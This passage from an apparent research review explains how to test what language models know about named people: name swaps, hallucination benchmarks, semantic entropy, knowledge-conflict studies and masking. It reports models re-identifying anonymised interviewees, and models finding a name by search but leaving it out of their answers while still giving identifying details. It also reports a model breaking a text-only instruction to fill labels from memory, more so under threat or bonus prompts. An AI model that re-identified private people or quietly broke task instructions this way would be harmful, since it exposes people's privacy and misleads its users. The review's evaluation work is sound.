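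The wording of the question also affects how often models make things up. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tested six models on more than 60,000 invented terms and names, such as a conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". The models treated the invention as real in 16.2% of answers to questions about whether it existed, but in 33.4% of answers to questions about what it meant. Rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The benchmark leaves out people's names, so it is only a rough guide to how models treat unknown people. Still, "When was Karin Söderqvist born?" presumes that she exists, just as asking what a term means presumes that the term exists, so a tester should expect it to produce more made-up answers than "Is there a nurse called Karin Söderqvist?".

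The model will refuse to answer for some control names and invent dates for others. The tester should count "I don't know" as an answer like any other, because dropping the refusals would leave only the controls for which the model guessed.

### What repeated sampling can expose

Asking a model the same question several times reveals many made-up answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, so at least two must be wrong, and we can tell this without knowing the true date. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the same research, also reports that a widely used chatbot gave three different titles for Kalai's dissertation.

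Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this idea into a measure. They collect several answers, group those that mean the same thing and calculate:

semantic entropy = −Σₘ p(m) × log₂ p(m)

Here p(m) is the share of answers with meaning m. Three different birthdays give an entropy of 1.58 bits, and the same birthday three times gives 0. A high value suggests the model is making the answer up.

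They tested the method on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other biographical material online. They split the biographies into 150 claims and had a model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered each question three more times. The entropy of these answers identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

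The grouping can separate answers that agree. For a claim about when a television service launched, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly flagged the claim as invented. It could make the same mistake with "Queens" and "New York City" in answers about Feynman.

At a low temperature, a model can repeat an invented answer so consistently that it looks like knowledge. If the most likely birthday has a probability of only 2%, a model at temperature 0 will still give that date nearly every time. The tester should therefore repeat the question at a temperature that lets the answers vary.

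Some errors stay the same when a model is asked the question again. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked models trivia and science questions and looked for wrong answers that recurred in all 15 additional attempts. Semantic entropy barely detected these. For Llama 3.1 8B on the trivia questions, a wrong answer that varied had higher entropy than a correct answer 92% of the time. For wrong answers that never varied, the figure was 52%, which is about chance.

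Larger models made fewer errors that varied across repeated samples, but about as many consistent errors. The largest model in this comparison had 72 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the best current models. If it does, repeated sampling will catch a smaller share of errors as models grow.

If a model always gives the same wrong birthday for one name and never gives it for others, that answer would pass every behavioural check described so far (repetition, paraphrase and name swap). Looking the date up in a reference work cannot establish whether the model invented it and happens to repeat it consistently, or learned an error about that person in training.

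A second model can help distinguish consistent inventions from knowledge. When Qwen2.5-14B consistently gave a wrong answer, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same mistake only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues did not test questions about private individuals, but consistent inventions about them probably differ between models too. If two models from different companies give the same hard-to-guess birthday for a person, it is more likely that they learned it from the same text, or that one learned it from the other's output, than that both invented it.

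## When the test misses real knowledge

Name-form cues and unstable answers mostly produce false positives. False negatives can occur when the tester uses an alias the model does not recognise, but they have several other causes too.

### Attributes that many people share

When the target shares an attribute with many of the control people, the claim's score has a ceiling, however well the model knows the target. Suppose the model makes the claim in a share b of its answers about the control names. The claim's probability for the target can't exceed 1, so:

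score = log₂ [P(claim | target name) ÷ b] ≤ log₂ (1 ÷ b)

| Share of control answers containing the claim (b) | Highest possible score |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 bits |
| 0.5 | 1 bit |
| 0.1 | 3.3 bits |
| 0.01 | 6.6 bits |

If a model describes half of all unknown violinists as married, "is married" can score at most 1 bit, even for a violinist whose wedding the model may have learned about from dozens of articles. If the model also settles on one answer for each unknown name, half of the control names will score just as high. A control name that the model treats as a misspelling of the target's name also raises b.

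The remedy is to choose replacements for whom the true answer is different. Tove Jansson, who created the Moomins, has a Swedish-looking name but was born in Helsinki. Suppose, for illustration, that a model gives "Sweden" a probability of 0.98 for Astrid Lindgren, 0.85 for invented Swedish names and 0.05 for Jansson. Lindgren's score is then 0.2 bits against the invented names and 4.3 bits against Jansson.

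But most of that increase comes from what the model knows about Jansson. A model that knew nothing about Lindgren and gave "Sweden" a probability of 0.85 because of her name would still score 4.1 bits. The comparison is more useful when the names suggest neither of the correct answers, as with the birth years of Adam Smith and Bessie Smith. A narrower claim, such as the name of a violinist's husband, also helps. The model will rarely give the same husband's name for unknown violinists, so b is close to zero.

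### Details that still identify the person

A longer prompt may identify the person without the name. If a model completes "Karin Söderqvist, who created Pippi Longstocking, was born in" with "Vimmerby", it has probably used knowledge of Astrid Lindgren, even though the answer looks like a template answer because it stayed the same after the swap. A famous book title is easy to spot, but a combination of ordinary details can also identify someone.

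In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often models can name a person from such details. They chose 822 people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about themselves. A language model used those pages to invent an interview with each person about using AI at work. Wen and Li removed all personal names from the interviews and asked other models to identify each interviewee.

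Without web access, three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, correctly named 15–28% of the interviewees. The older GPT-4.1 Mini named 2.8%. The best results with web search were 47.0–48.3%, and some of those correct answers also relied on memory. In 184 of its correct identifications, Kimi K3 searched for the right name before that name had appeared in its search results. It still got 81% of these right when Wen and Li turned search off. All the interviewees had put information about themselves online, so the rates are probably lower for most private citizens.

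Removing other names from the text made people only a little harder to identify. Wen and Li took 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved and used standard software to mask named entities, such as places and organisations. The models' average accuracy in identifying the person fell from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one model still succeeded in 85.3% of the interviews. Most of these models had web search, and the text still contained combinations of details that could identify someone, such as a job description together with a project and a period of time.

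Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, reducing average accuracy to 34.2%. But some models attributed the contradictions to transcription errors and still named the right person. A model might also treat a replacement name as an error, although Wen and Li did not test this.

Not every model can identify people like this. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) tested a fill-in-the-blank model on Wikipedia biographies with the names masked. Without background texts, the model restored only 0.82% of the personal names. It restored about 74% when it had access to a collection of background texts that included the original biographies, but less than 3% when the collection left them out.

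A tester can check for this problem by deleting the name from the prompt and asking the model under test who the text is about. If the model names the target person, replacing the name alone is not enough.

### Renaming linked facts together

*SynthWorlds* describes a way to remove such clues by renaming a whole network of people, places, works and institutions. The researchers used language models to turn 161,000 linked facts from Wikidata into more than 6,000 pages in two versions, one with real names and one with invented ones. The science fiction writer Robert Silverberg became Yardley Raleth Quor, and his birthplace, Brooklyn, became Myrthwood. His prizes and the writers who influenced him also got new names.

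Related names had to stay consistent. If Toronto became Metrovale, for example, the University of Toronto became the University of Metrovale. The researchers moved every date forward by 39 years, so Silverberg's birth year of 1935 became 1974 for Quor. This kept the order of events and the time between them the same.

Careless renaming can still give the original away. "Torioka" is a poor replacement for Tokyo because it still sounds Japanese, and a mountain 8,848 metres high is recognizable as Everest. The researchers therefore left out physical measurements and population figures. They also told a model that each page described something real under a false name, asked it to guess the real subject, and removed the pages it guessed correctly. Some traces remain. For example, Quor's birthday is still 15 January, the same as Silverberg's.

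The researchers then wrote 1,200 questions that each require a chain of two to four facts. One question is what year the screenwriter of "The City on the Edge of Forever" was nominated for a particular award. The scores below measure the word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 100.

| Model | Information available | Real names | Invented names | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
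| GPT-5-mini | memory only | 21.6 | 0.2 | 21.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | relevant pages supplied | 88.1 | 90.1 | −2.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | memory only | 21.6 | 1.8 | 19.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | relevant pages supplied | 73.6 | 82.8 | −9.2 |

No model could have learned the invented facts in training, so scores near zero in the memory-only test show that the renaming worked. When the models had the relevant pages, they did slightly better with invented names than with real ones. The researchers suggest that stored knowledge had distracted the models from the text. The difference is small enough to be due to chance for GPT-5-mini but not for gpt-oss-120b.

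Stored knowledge remained useful in another task, in which the model had to get from one page to another by following links. GPT-5-mini succeeded in 50.8% of attempts with real names and 19.8% with invented ones. When it could also read the text of each page, its success rates were 52.3% and 30.6%.

These gaps reflect knowledge of everything with a name, including Brooklyn and the prizes, so they can't show what a model knows about Silverberg in particular. To test that, one could compare the original text with two altered versions, one that changes only his name and one that also changes the details linked to him. If the model still makes a claim when only the name changes, but not when the details change too, it probably recognised him from the details. It may instead have inferred the claim directly from a detail, as it could infer "Sweden" from a Swedish book title.

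### Refusals that hide what the model knows

A model that declines to discuss any named person gives the same answer for the target and every control name. The scores are then zero, and it looks as though the model has no more knowledge of the target than of the controls.

Even allowing a model to answer "unsure" can hide a lot of knowledge. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked several models about well-known entries in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia. Llama 3 70B answered 11.2% of the questions correctly when it could reply "unsure" and 23.0% when software blocked that reply. Llama 2 70B improved much less, from 16.0% to 18.3%. Some of the extra correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Blocking "unsure" for control names too would show how many lucky guesses to expect.

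Tao and colleagues also used a much looser measure, which counts a fact as retained if any of the 100 most likely tokens shares three consecutive characters with the correct answer. Llama 3 70B scored 92.1%, but many of the matches could be accidental, since "Mark" would count as a match for "Marseille".

A simpler remedy is to ask twice. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) first let the model decline, then repeated the declined questions with an instruction to answer. It also varied how strongly the first prompt encouraged caution. All five models in this comparison gave fewer correct answers when the prompt encouraged caution most than when it encouraged caution least.

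In a name swap, the second round has to include the control names too. The tester should report the two rounds separately because forced answers contain more guesses. Pan and colleagues warn that their method may not work when a model refuses on safety grounds. That is a serious limitation for questions about private citizens, which a model may refuse to answer in order to protect their privacy.

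When Wen and Li instructed the models not to identify anyone, average accuracy fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. But of the responses that withheld the name, 37% came after the model had already found it through web search, and 58% still described the person's distinguishing details. One model used the person's real name in two of its eight searches, received eight pages that named the person, and then left the name out of its answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never gave a correct name under this instruction, although its search results contained the name for 62% of the interviews.

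Much of this information came from the web, so the figures don't measure what the models remembered. But they show that a model's final answer is a poor guide to the information it has available. If possible, the tester should also read the model's search queries and reasoning. Declining to answer about the target while answering about every control is also evidence that the model knows of the target, although the cause may be a filter the developer set up for that name.

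### Facts the model doesn't use

A model may answer a question wrongly even though it can state the facts it needs. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* using Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, then adds a fact that rules one of them out. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lecture and became a foreign member of the Royal Society, but never won the Nobel Prize in Physics. The options are Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the answer is Witten.

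Hu and colleagues asked the model, in separate conversations, whether Einstein had won the prize and whether Witten had. They also repeated the main question with a profile of each scientist in the prompt. The table shows five of the eight settings they tested.

| Model | Wrong, names only (%) | Wrong, profiles supplied (%) | Share of names-only errors where both separate answers were right (%) |
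|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low thinking | 23.9 | 0.2 | 60.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high thinking | 6.2 | 0.0 | 36.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 37.2 | 3.4 | 55.1 |
| GPT-5.2, low thinking | 11.8 | 0.0 | 57.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low thinking | 2.5 | 0.0 | 78.1 |

The models made almost no mistakes when the prompt contained both profiles, so they could compare them. They made many more from memory, often while answering both separate questions correctly. Thinking for longer helped Claude a lot but didn't help Gemini, whose error rate may be low partly because it helped write the questions. Errors were less common when the wrong option was the more famous scientist, so the models weren't just choosing the more famous one.

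The last column probably overstates how often the models had the knowledge. Random guessing would get both yes-or-no questions right a quarter of the time, and "no" is a safe guess about the Nobel Prize for almost any physicist. Still, the separate answers were informative. With low thinking, Claude chose the wrong scientist in 19.0% of the cases where both answers were right and in 39.7% of the other cases.

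A tester who used only the main question would often conclude that the model lacked facts it could state when asked directly, so it is better to ask about each fact separately and apply the name swap to that question. If the question is whether the person won a Nobel Prize, "yes" for Einstein would be good evidence, because the model should answer "no" for invented physicists. "No" for Witten would score close to zero, because hardly anyone has won the prize.

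### What one failed prompt can show

If a model doesn't make a claim about the target, the prompt may have failed to retrieve a fact the model knows. The result of one prompt is therefore a lower bound on what the model knows, and further prompts can only raise it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, estimated how much a direct question can miss. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the fact that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. They tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage up to the answer. They tested whether the model could recall the fact by asking about it without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions (where Oasis first played, and which band first played at the Boardwalk).

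The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% without thinking and 11–12% with thinking. This measure is strict because a model had to answer all four versions of a question correctly more often than not, so a single question would miss fewer facts. The passages, typically about 100 words long, may also have helped the models guess, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts.

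Recall was worse for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-read fifth of the pages and could recall 63.3% of those it had stored. For the most-read fifth, it had stored 99.5% and could recall 84.6% of those. A name swap with one direct question is therefore more likely to miss knowledge about lesser-known people.

Changing the direction of the question mattered more than changing its wording, which had no significant effect overall. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. In a multiple-choice test, the models did at least about as well in reverse. For Lindgren's birthplace, a reasonable set of prompts would include:

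- a direct question in two wordings, such as "In which town was Astrid Lindgren born?"
- the same question with four Swedish towns to choose from
- the reverse question, "Which children's author was born in Vimmerby?"
- each of these again with thinking switched on

The reverse question has no personal name to swap, so the tester has to change the town instead. If the model also answers "Astrid Lindgren" for Västervik, that may just be its default answer for Swedish children's authors.

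More prompts also give the model more chances to guess correctly, and some wordings favour common answers, as they did with BERT. The tester should therefore write the prompts for the type of fact before seeing any results, and use the same set for every name. Any decision to drop a wording should depend on results for other people. The target and control names also need the same rule for success, such as at least one correct answer in six prompts. If each prompt has a 5% chance of a lucky guess, and the guesses are independent, about one control in four would pass under that rule.

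Even a good set of prompts can miss knowledge that a model has. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports that scoring answers from the internal activity of three models revealed more knowledge than any method based on their output, by a relative average of 40%.

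## Swapping names in a text the model is given

When a model is asked to answer from a text in its prompt, the text determines the correct answer, and the model's stored knowledge can cause errors. For example, if the text describes a plumber named Astrid Lindgren and the model says she is an author, it has used what it learned about the real Lindgren instead of the text.

A difference between names therefore counts against the model, as in a bias audit. The control names are still needed to show whether an error comes from knowledge of the person or from cues in the name.

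A model's memory can cause errors in two situations. In the first, called a knowledge conflict, the text contradicts what the model has learned, as in the plumber example. In the second, the text omits the fact in question, so the correct response is that the text doesn't give it. Wang and Song point out that most earlier research dealt with conflicts.

### Replacing the answer in a passage

The standard way to create a conflict comes from Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. It works as follows:

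1. Find questions whose answer is a named person, organisation or location, a date or a number.
2. Give the model each question with a passage that contains the answer, and keep the questions it gets right.
3. Replace the answer with something else everywhere in the passage.
4. Ask again, and record whether the model gives the original answer, the substitute or a third answer.

One passage stated that the United States declared war on Germany in 1917. Longpre and colleagues changed "Germany" to "Taiwan" and asked whom the US fought in the First World War. The model still answered "Germany", which no longer appeared in the passage. They summarised such cases in a memorization ratio:

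memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

They chose the substitutes in four ways. The table shows how each changed a passage about Saint Peter guarding the gates of heaven, and how often human graders found that kind of replacement grammatical in its passage. The unaltered passages scored 98%.

| Policy | Substitute | Example | Judged fluent |
|---|---|---|---|
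| Corpus | another answer of the same type from the same dataset | Mary Quant | 84% |
| Popularity | a person with a chosen number of Wikipedia readers | John Wayne | 98% |
| Type swap | an answer of a different type | the United Nations | 16% |
| Alias | another name for the same person or thing | Simon Peter | 86% |

The main experiments used T5, a Google model that Longpre and colleagues trained to answer questions from one retrieved passage. After a corpus substitution, the version trained on Natural Questions, a large set of general-knowledge questions, rarely gave the substitute answer more than half the time. It reverted to the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version trained on news questions reverted in up to 75%. Reverting happened mostly when the original answer had occurred in training. The memorization ratio was 27.1% for new questions with such answers and 1.5% for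 new questions whose answers had not occurred in training.

Larger models reverted more often. On familiar questions, the ratio rose from under 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Extending that trend in 2021 would have wrongly predicted that today's models ignore almost all text that contradicts what they learned in training.

Many of the remaining answers were neither the original nor the substitute. Longpre and colleagues inspected 40 such answers from tests with corpus substitutions and found that the model had made up almost half of them. When a passage gave the meaning of "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile" instead of "The Crazy Chicken", the model answered "the oiled bird". The memorization ratio leaves such answers out, so a low ratio doesn't mean that the model read the passage correctly.

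When a type swap replaced a date or number with a name in a passage for a familiar question, the model reverted at least 83% of the time. Longpre and colleagues suggest this could be useful resistance to obvious misinformation. Even alias swaps, which don't change any facts, led to a third answer at least 15% of the time. Some of these answers were only shortened forms of a correct name, which the strict scoring didn't accept.

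Adding passages with swapped answers to the training data nearly eliminated the reverting. On questions from the training set, the ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. Accuracy rose from 21.4% to 25.8% on unaltered news questions, which the model had not trained on, but fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions.

### A different test from a name swap

Longpre and colleagues swapped the answer and left the subject of the question alone. Their method would change "Astrid Lindgren was born in Vimmerby" to, say, "Astrid Lindgren was born in Västervik". A name swap would instead replace "Astrid Lindgren" and keep "Vimmerby". Even when the answer is a person, as in "Who wrote Pippi Longstocking?", their method replaces the author's name and keeps the book title, which is the cue for recalling the author.

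An answer swap makes the text false, so a model that answers from memory instead gives the true answer. After a name swap, the text could still be true, since two people can share a name. The model can follow a text about a plumber named Astrid Lindgren without contradicting anything it has learned.

An answer swap also has no control names, so it cannot show whether a reverted answer such as "Sweden" comes from knowledge of Lindgren or from her Swedish-looking name.

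### More passages and better training

A year later, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, found that models seldom reverted if they had learned to use many passages. They tested FiD, a system also built on T5 that can process 100 passages at once, and replaced the answer in every passage. The first row of the table gives the earlier result as they restated it. All figures except the numbers of passages are percentages of answers to Natural Questions.

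| Passages in training | Passages in the test | Original answer | Substitute | Third answer | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Longpre and colleagues) | 1 | 17 | 47 | 36 | 27 |
| 1 | 1 | 10.1 | 61.1 | 28.8 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1.1 | 71.3 | 27.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.4 | 64.5 | 33.1 | 3.6 |

The third row shows that most of the difference came from training. A model trained with 100 passages hardly ever reverted, even when tested with only one. Chen and colleagues explain this by how often the training passages contained the answer: 88.7% of the time with 100 passages and 48.5% with one. A model learns to take its answers from the passages when they usually contain them. On TriviaQA, another set of questions, the ratio was higher but followed the same pattern, falling from 34.8% to 8.5%.

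Memory had more influence when the passages disagreed. After Chen and colleagues changed the answer in a random half of the passages that contained it, the model gave the original answer in 52% of cases and the substitute in 25%. On TriviaQA the figures were 59% and 15%. They conclude that the model used memory to choose between the two answers. The random substitutes may also have fitted their passages badly, since the model favoured the original less when the substitute was more realistic.

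A model can also copy an answer from a passage without understanding the passage. Chen and colleagues negated sentences, so that a passage about the Buffalo Bills stated that the 1995 team did not win its division. With 100 passages and every relevant sentence negated, the model still gave the original answer 71% of the time.

### Measuring how far a text moves the answer

A memorization ratio is a single figure for a whole set of questions. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, wanted a score for each text and each name. Their persuasion score measures how far one text, c, moves the model's answers to a question about a particular person or thing:

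persuasion(c) = Σₐ P(a | c, question) × log₂ [P(a | c, question) ÷ P(a | question)]

Here a runs over the possible answers, and P(a | question) is the answer's average probability over all the texts in the test. The susceptibility score for a name is the average persuasion score of those texts. Du and colleagues use natural logarithms, which give the same scores in a different unit.

Suppose one text says a woman was born in Norway and another says she was born in Portugal. For an unknown woman, the model always answers with the country in the text. Each country then has an average probability of 0.5, so each text scores 1 bit and her susceptibility is 1 bit. For Lindgren, the model answers "Sweden" with a probability of 0.9 whichever text it is given, and the country in the text with a probability of 0.1. Only that 0.1 depends on the text, so her susceptibility is 0.1 bits.

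Du and colleagues tested 122 types of fact on the Pythia models, each with 50 real names and 50 invented ones. Their test is closer to a name swap than the earlier work because the questions stay the same while the subject changes. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, real names were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 types with open questions and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility was also slightly lower when the name and the correct answer had often appeared close together in the training data (a correlation of −0.23).

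The scores don't show whether a text made the model more or less likely to accept the text's claim, so the tester has to look at the answers too. Du and colleagues also used only the probabilities of the next token, which can't distinguish two answers that start with the same token. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes a later version of the persuasion score that compares the meanings of answers.

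### Conflicts with more recent models

When a prompt includes a single false sentence, recent models nearly always answer in line with it. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) put a false statement, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, before each of 450 questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6%.

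The models followed the statement less often when the conversation began with their own answer from memory. The rate fell to 85.1% for Claude and 84.0% for GPT-5.5. The second prompt also included a warning that a new source disagreed, which may have contributed to the drop. In this condition, all five models in the study were more likely to keep their own answer if the subject was well known.

The wording of the task had the largest effect. All five models followed the document almost every time when told to rely only on it. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it in 6% to 71% of cases, depending on the model.

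Jeripity Venkata argues that such differences explain why earlier studies disagreed. This is plausible, but the comparison with Longpre and colleagues misreports 47% as the share of answers that ignored the document. According to Chen and colleagues' table, 47% of answers followed the document and 17% reverted to memory.

### Celebrity names in texts about ordinary people

Wang and Song introduced the name swap to this line of research in November 2026. They used 995 public figures, mainly actors, athletes, musicians and politicians, whose English Wikipedia biographies were the most read over the preceding year.

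For each figure, they wrote short texts about an ordinary person and inserted the celebrity's name and the control names (a shared first name, a shared surname, a one-letter variant and an invented name) in turn. The model had to label the person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender, or choose "cannot determine". The prompt told it to use only what the text stated or clearly implied. There were four kinds of text:

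- an open conflict, which gave the details directly, as in the example of the 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg
- an implied conflict, which gave a birth year and described somebody who repairs pipes and installs boilers
- a silent text, about joining a choir or keeping a garden
- a consistent text, with details that were true of the celebrity

They tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna in October 2026, with 121,594 different prompts for each model. To guard against chance findings, they looked for patterns in 300 of the figures and fixed their predictions before checking them on the other 695.

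None of the three models answered from memory when the text conflicted with it. In the open conflicts, they labelled the celebrity's occupation correctly at least 99.9% of the time. Claude was right in only 93.9% of the implied conflicts, but none of its mistakes matched the celebrity's real details, so it presumably misread the hints.

### Gaps filled from memory

When the text didn't state the person's occupation, age or country, the result differed for one model. With the celebrity's name in the text, GPT-5.6 Luna assigned the celebrity's real occupation 17.0% of the time, the real age bracket 14.9% and the real country 6.8%. It never assigned these labels when the text had an invented control name. Claude and Gemini always answered that they couldn't determine the occupation, age or country.

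GPT-5.6 Luna supplied 359 such labels for celebrities, and 354 of them (98.6%) were true of the celebrity. Of the 167 occupations it gave, 163 were correct, which is strong evidence of stored knowledge because guessing from the name could hardly have done so well. Because so many of the labels were true, a fact check would catch only five of the 359 errors. A human checker who recognised the names might make the same mistake as the model. Conflict tests would not reveal the problem, since this model passed all of them.

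The effect was stronger for people with lasting fame. For occupations, it was 30.7 points for people who had attracted steady attention throughout the year and 7.3 points for those whose readership had spiked in a single month. The total number of readers made no clear difference. Lasting fame probably leaves more text for a model to learn from, though Wang and Song didn't have access to the training data.

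They also report that the effect occurred only for figures the model recognised, but there were only 14 figures it didn't recognise. If the model had the same 17% chance of filling in an occupation for each of those, there would still be about a 7% chance that it did so for none of them.

### Recognising a name and using it

Before the labelling task, Wang and Song asked the models whether they knew of each person. All three recognised at least 92.7% of the celebrities. Gemini also reported recognising about a fifth of the invented names, but it left every occupation, age and country blank in the silent texts. A model's false report of recognising a name therefore poorly predicts how it will label a text.

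The results for the one-letter variants support the same conclusion. When asked about them directly, Claude named the celebrity as a similar person in 66.0% of cases, GPT-5.6 Luna in 79.2% and Gemini in 95.3%. Yet in the silent texts, GPT-5.6 Luna hardly ever used the celebrity's details for these variants and instead treated the person as somebody else.

The models were less strict about gender. All three often inferred it from invented names too, although the instructions didn't allow it.

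### Instructions that encourage guessing

Wang and Song then added one of three sentences to the prompt: a request for speed, a threat to compare labels with expert labels and remove annotators with low accuracy, or a promise of a bonus for every label other than "cannot determine". The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often GPT-5.6 Luna gave the remembered label for a celebrity than for an invented name in the silent texts.

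| Added sentence | Occupation | Age | Country |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0 | 14.9 | 6.8 |
| Speed | 20.0 | 16.8 | 11.0 |
| Threat | 25.7 | 23.1 | 16.6 |
| Bonus | 29.3 | 27.4 | 14.6 |

The bonus rewarded guessing, so an increase was unsurprising. The threat is more worrying because a researcher might add a similar sentence to encourage careful work. The model may have taken "accuracy" to mean truth about the celebrity, and 97.6% of its unsupported labels under the threat were true. A safer instruction would define an accurate label as one the text supports.

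None of the three sentences had much effect on Claude or Gemini, with differences of at most 0.1 points. In the conflict texts, all three models still followed the text.

### Effects without a remembered answer

A model's stored knowledge can influence its judgements even if no remembered fact appears in its output. Wang and Song turned their texts into notes about job applicants and asked for a leadership rating from 1 to 10, based only on the note. When a note mentioned only hobbies, using a celebrity's name instead of an invented one raised Gemini's average rating by 0.28 points, from 1.08 to 1.36. Gemini had never filled in a celebrity's occupation, so a test of factual labels alone would have missed this influence.

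For GPT-5.6 Luna the increase was 0.22 points, but it was not significant in the held-out group after correction for the number of tests. Claude gave nearly everybody a 5. A sentence saying that the applicant had once met the celebrity at an airport raised GPT-5.6 Luna's rating by 0.19 points when the note was sparse and lowered it by 0.25 when the note was detailed. These shifts are small on a ten-point scale, but they could change the order of applicants with similar scores.

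Ratings are especially sensitive to the choice of control names. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that models rated writers as less self-disciplined when their names suggested that they were Asian, Arab, Black or Hispanic. If the control names suggested a different origin from the celebrities' names, such stereotypes could cause a rating gap. Wang and Song reduced this risk by matching region and gender.

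Familiar names may also make a text easier to reason about. *MemoReason* compares 100 Wikipedia introductions with versions that replace the real names, dates and numbers with invented ones. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the replacements, all nine models did significantly worse on the invented versions. The largest drop for any type of question was 15.7 percentage points, for a small open model. When the models failed on an invented version, they rarely gave the answer from the real one, so familiarity had evidently helped in some way other than supplying the answer.

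This contrasts with the SynthWorlds experiments, in which models given the relevant pages did slightly better on invented names. One model, gpt-oss-120b, was tested in both studies, and its accuracy changed in opposite directions. The reason is unclear because the texts and questions differed in many ways. A tester can't treat a drop in accuracy after a swap as proof that the original answers came from memory unless the wrong answers match the remembered facts.

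*MemoReason* also includes questions that the text doesn't answer. If models tended to fill such gaps from memory, they should decline more reliably when the names are invented. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 Instruct did, by 4.2 points, but a version of the same model trained to reason at length declined less reliably, by 5.5 points. Filling gaps from memory therefore seems to depend on the model, as in Wang and Song's study.

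### Two remedies and their costs

Wang and Song tested two ways to stop GPT-5.6 Luna from filling gaps. The first was a reminder that the person might share a name with a public figure but was somebody else. The second, name masking, replaced the name with a placeholder. Each reduced the difference between celebrities and invented names to zero for occupation, age and country. Accuracy stayed at 99% or higher when the text did give these details.

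The reminder made GPT-5.6 Luna too cautious about gender, even though the texts indicated gender through pronouns. Its accuracy on gender fell from 85.9% to 77.7% with the reminder, and the share of cases in which it declined to answer rose from 8.0% to 11.2%. Claude and Gemini were almost unaffected.

Masking had the opposite effect, raising accuracy on gender to 100% for all three models, presumably because the models had only the pronouns to go by. But the software has to find every mention of the person, and masking doesn't work when the task requires the name, for example to work out which of several people a text refers to. Masking also removes the gender cues in names, which some studies need.

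In these short texts about gardens and choirs, the name was the only clue to the celebrity, but a real article would usually contain others. Wen and Li's experiments with anonymous interviews suggest that a capable model could often identify a person from those clues even with the name masked, so the perfect result may not hold for real articles.

A third option is to label each text with and without the name and to use the masked label if the two differ. For GPT-5.6 Luna, this raised overall accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%. It doubles the number of requests, but the share of labels that differ also shows how much the names affect the results. A sample would be enough to measure that effect.

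The study ran each prompt only once, so the results don't show how much the labels vary between runs. It covered only people who were prominent on English Wikipedia, and the labels didn't include sensitive matters such as health. Wang and Song also counted only exact matches with the Wikidata labels, so GPT-5.6 Luna may have used its memory more often than they reported.

### Judges that reject the reference answer

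Language models have relied on memory over a supplied text much more often in automated grading. Developers commonly use one model to mark another's answers against a reference answer. In *Judging Against the Reference* (January 2026), Lee, Hwang and colleagues replaced the reference answers with wrong ones and tested whether 13 grading models still marked according to them.

One question asked who won the award for best goalkeeper at the 2006 football World Cup. The original reference answer was Gianluigi Buffon. A random swap replaced him with an unrelated person, Joyce John II, and a plausible swap replaced him with another goalkeeper, Jens Lehmann. The judge then marked one answer that matched the new reference and one that named Buffon, and it should have accepted only the first.

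The table shows how often six of the judges did so after random swaps on Natural Questions.

| Judge | Accepted the answer that matched the new reference (%) | Rejected the original answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.8 | 91.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.3 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 50.6 | 88.7 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning version | 98.2 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning version | 96.2 | 70.7 |
| GPT-5 | 98.7 | 92.6 |

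GPT-4o rejected nearly three quarters of the answers that matched the reference. It only had to recognize that two answers agreed, which it did almost perfectly with the original references. With plausible swaps, it accepted 71.2% of the matching answers. The reasoning versions of Qwen3 mostly erred in the other direction by accepting true answers that contradicted the reference. On a set of science questions, the smaller version did this in 76% of cases.

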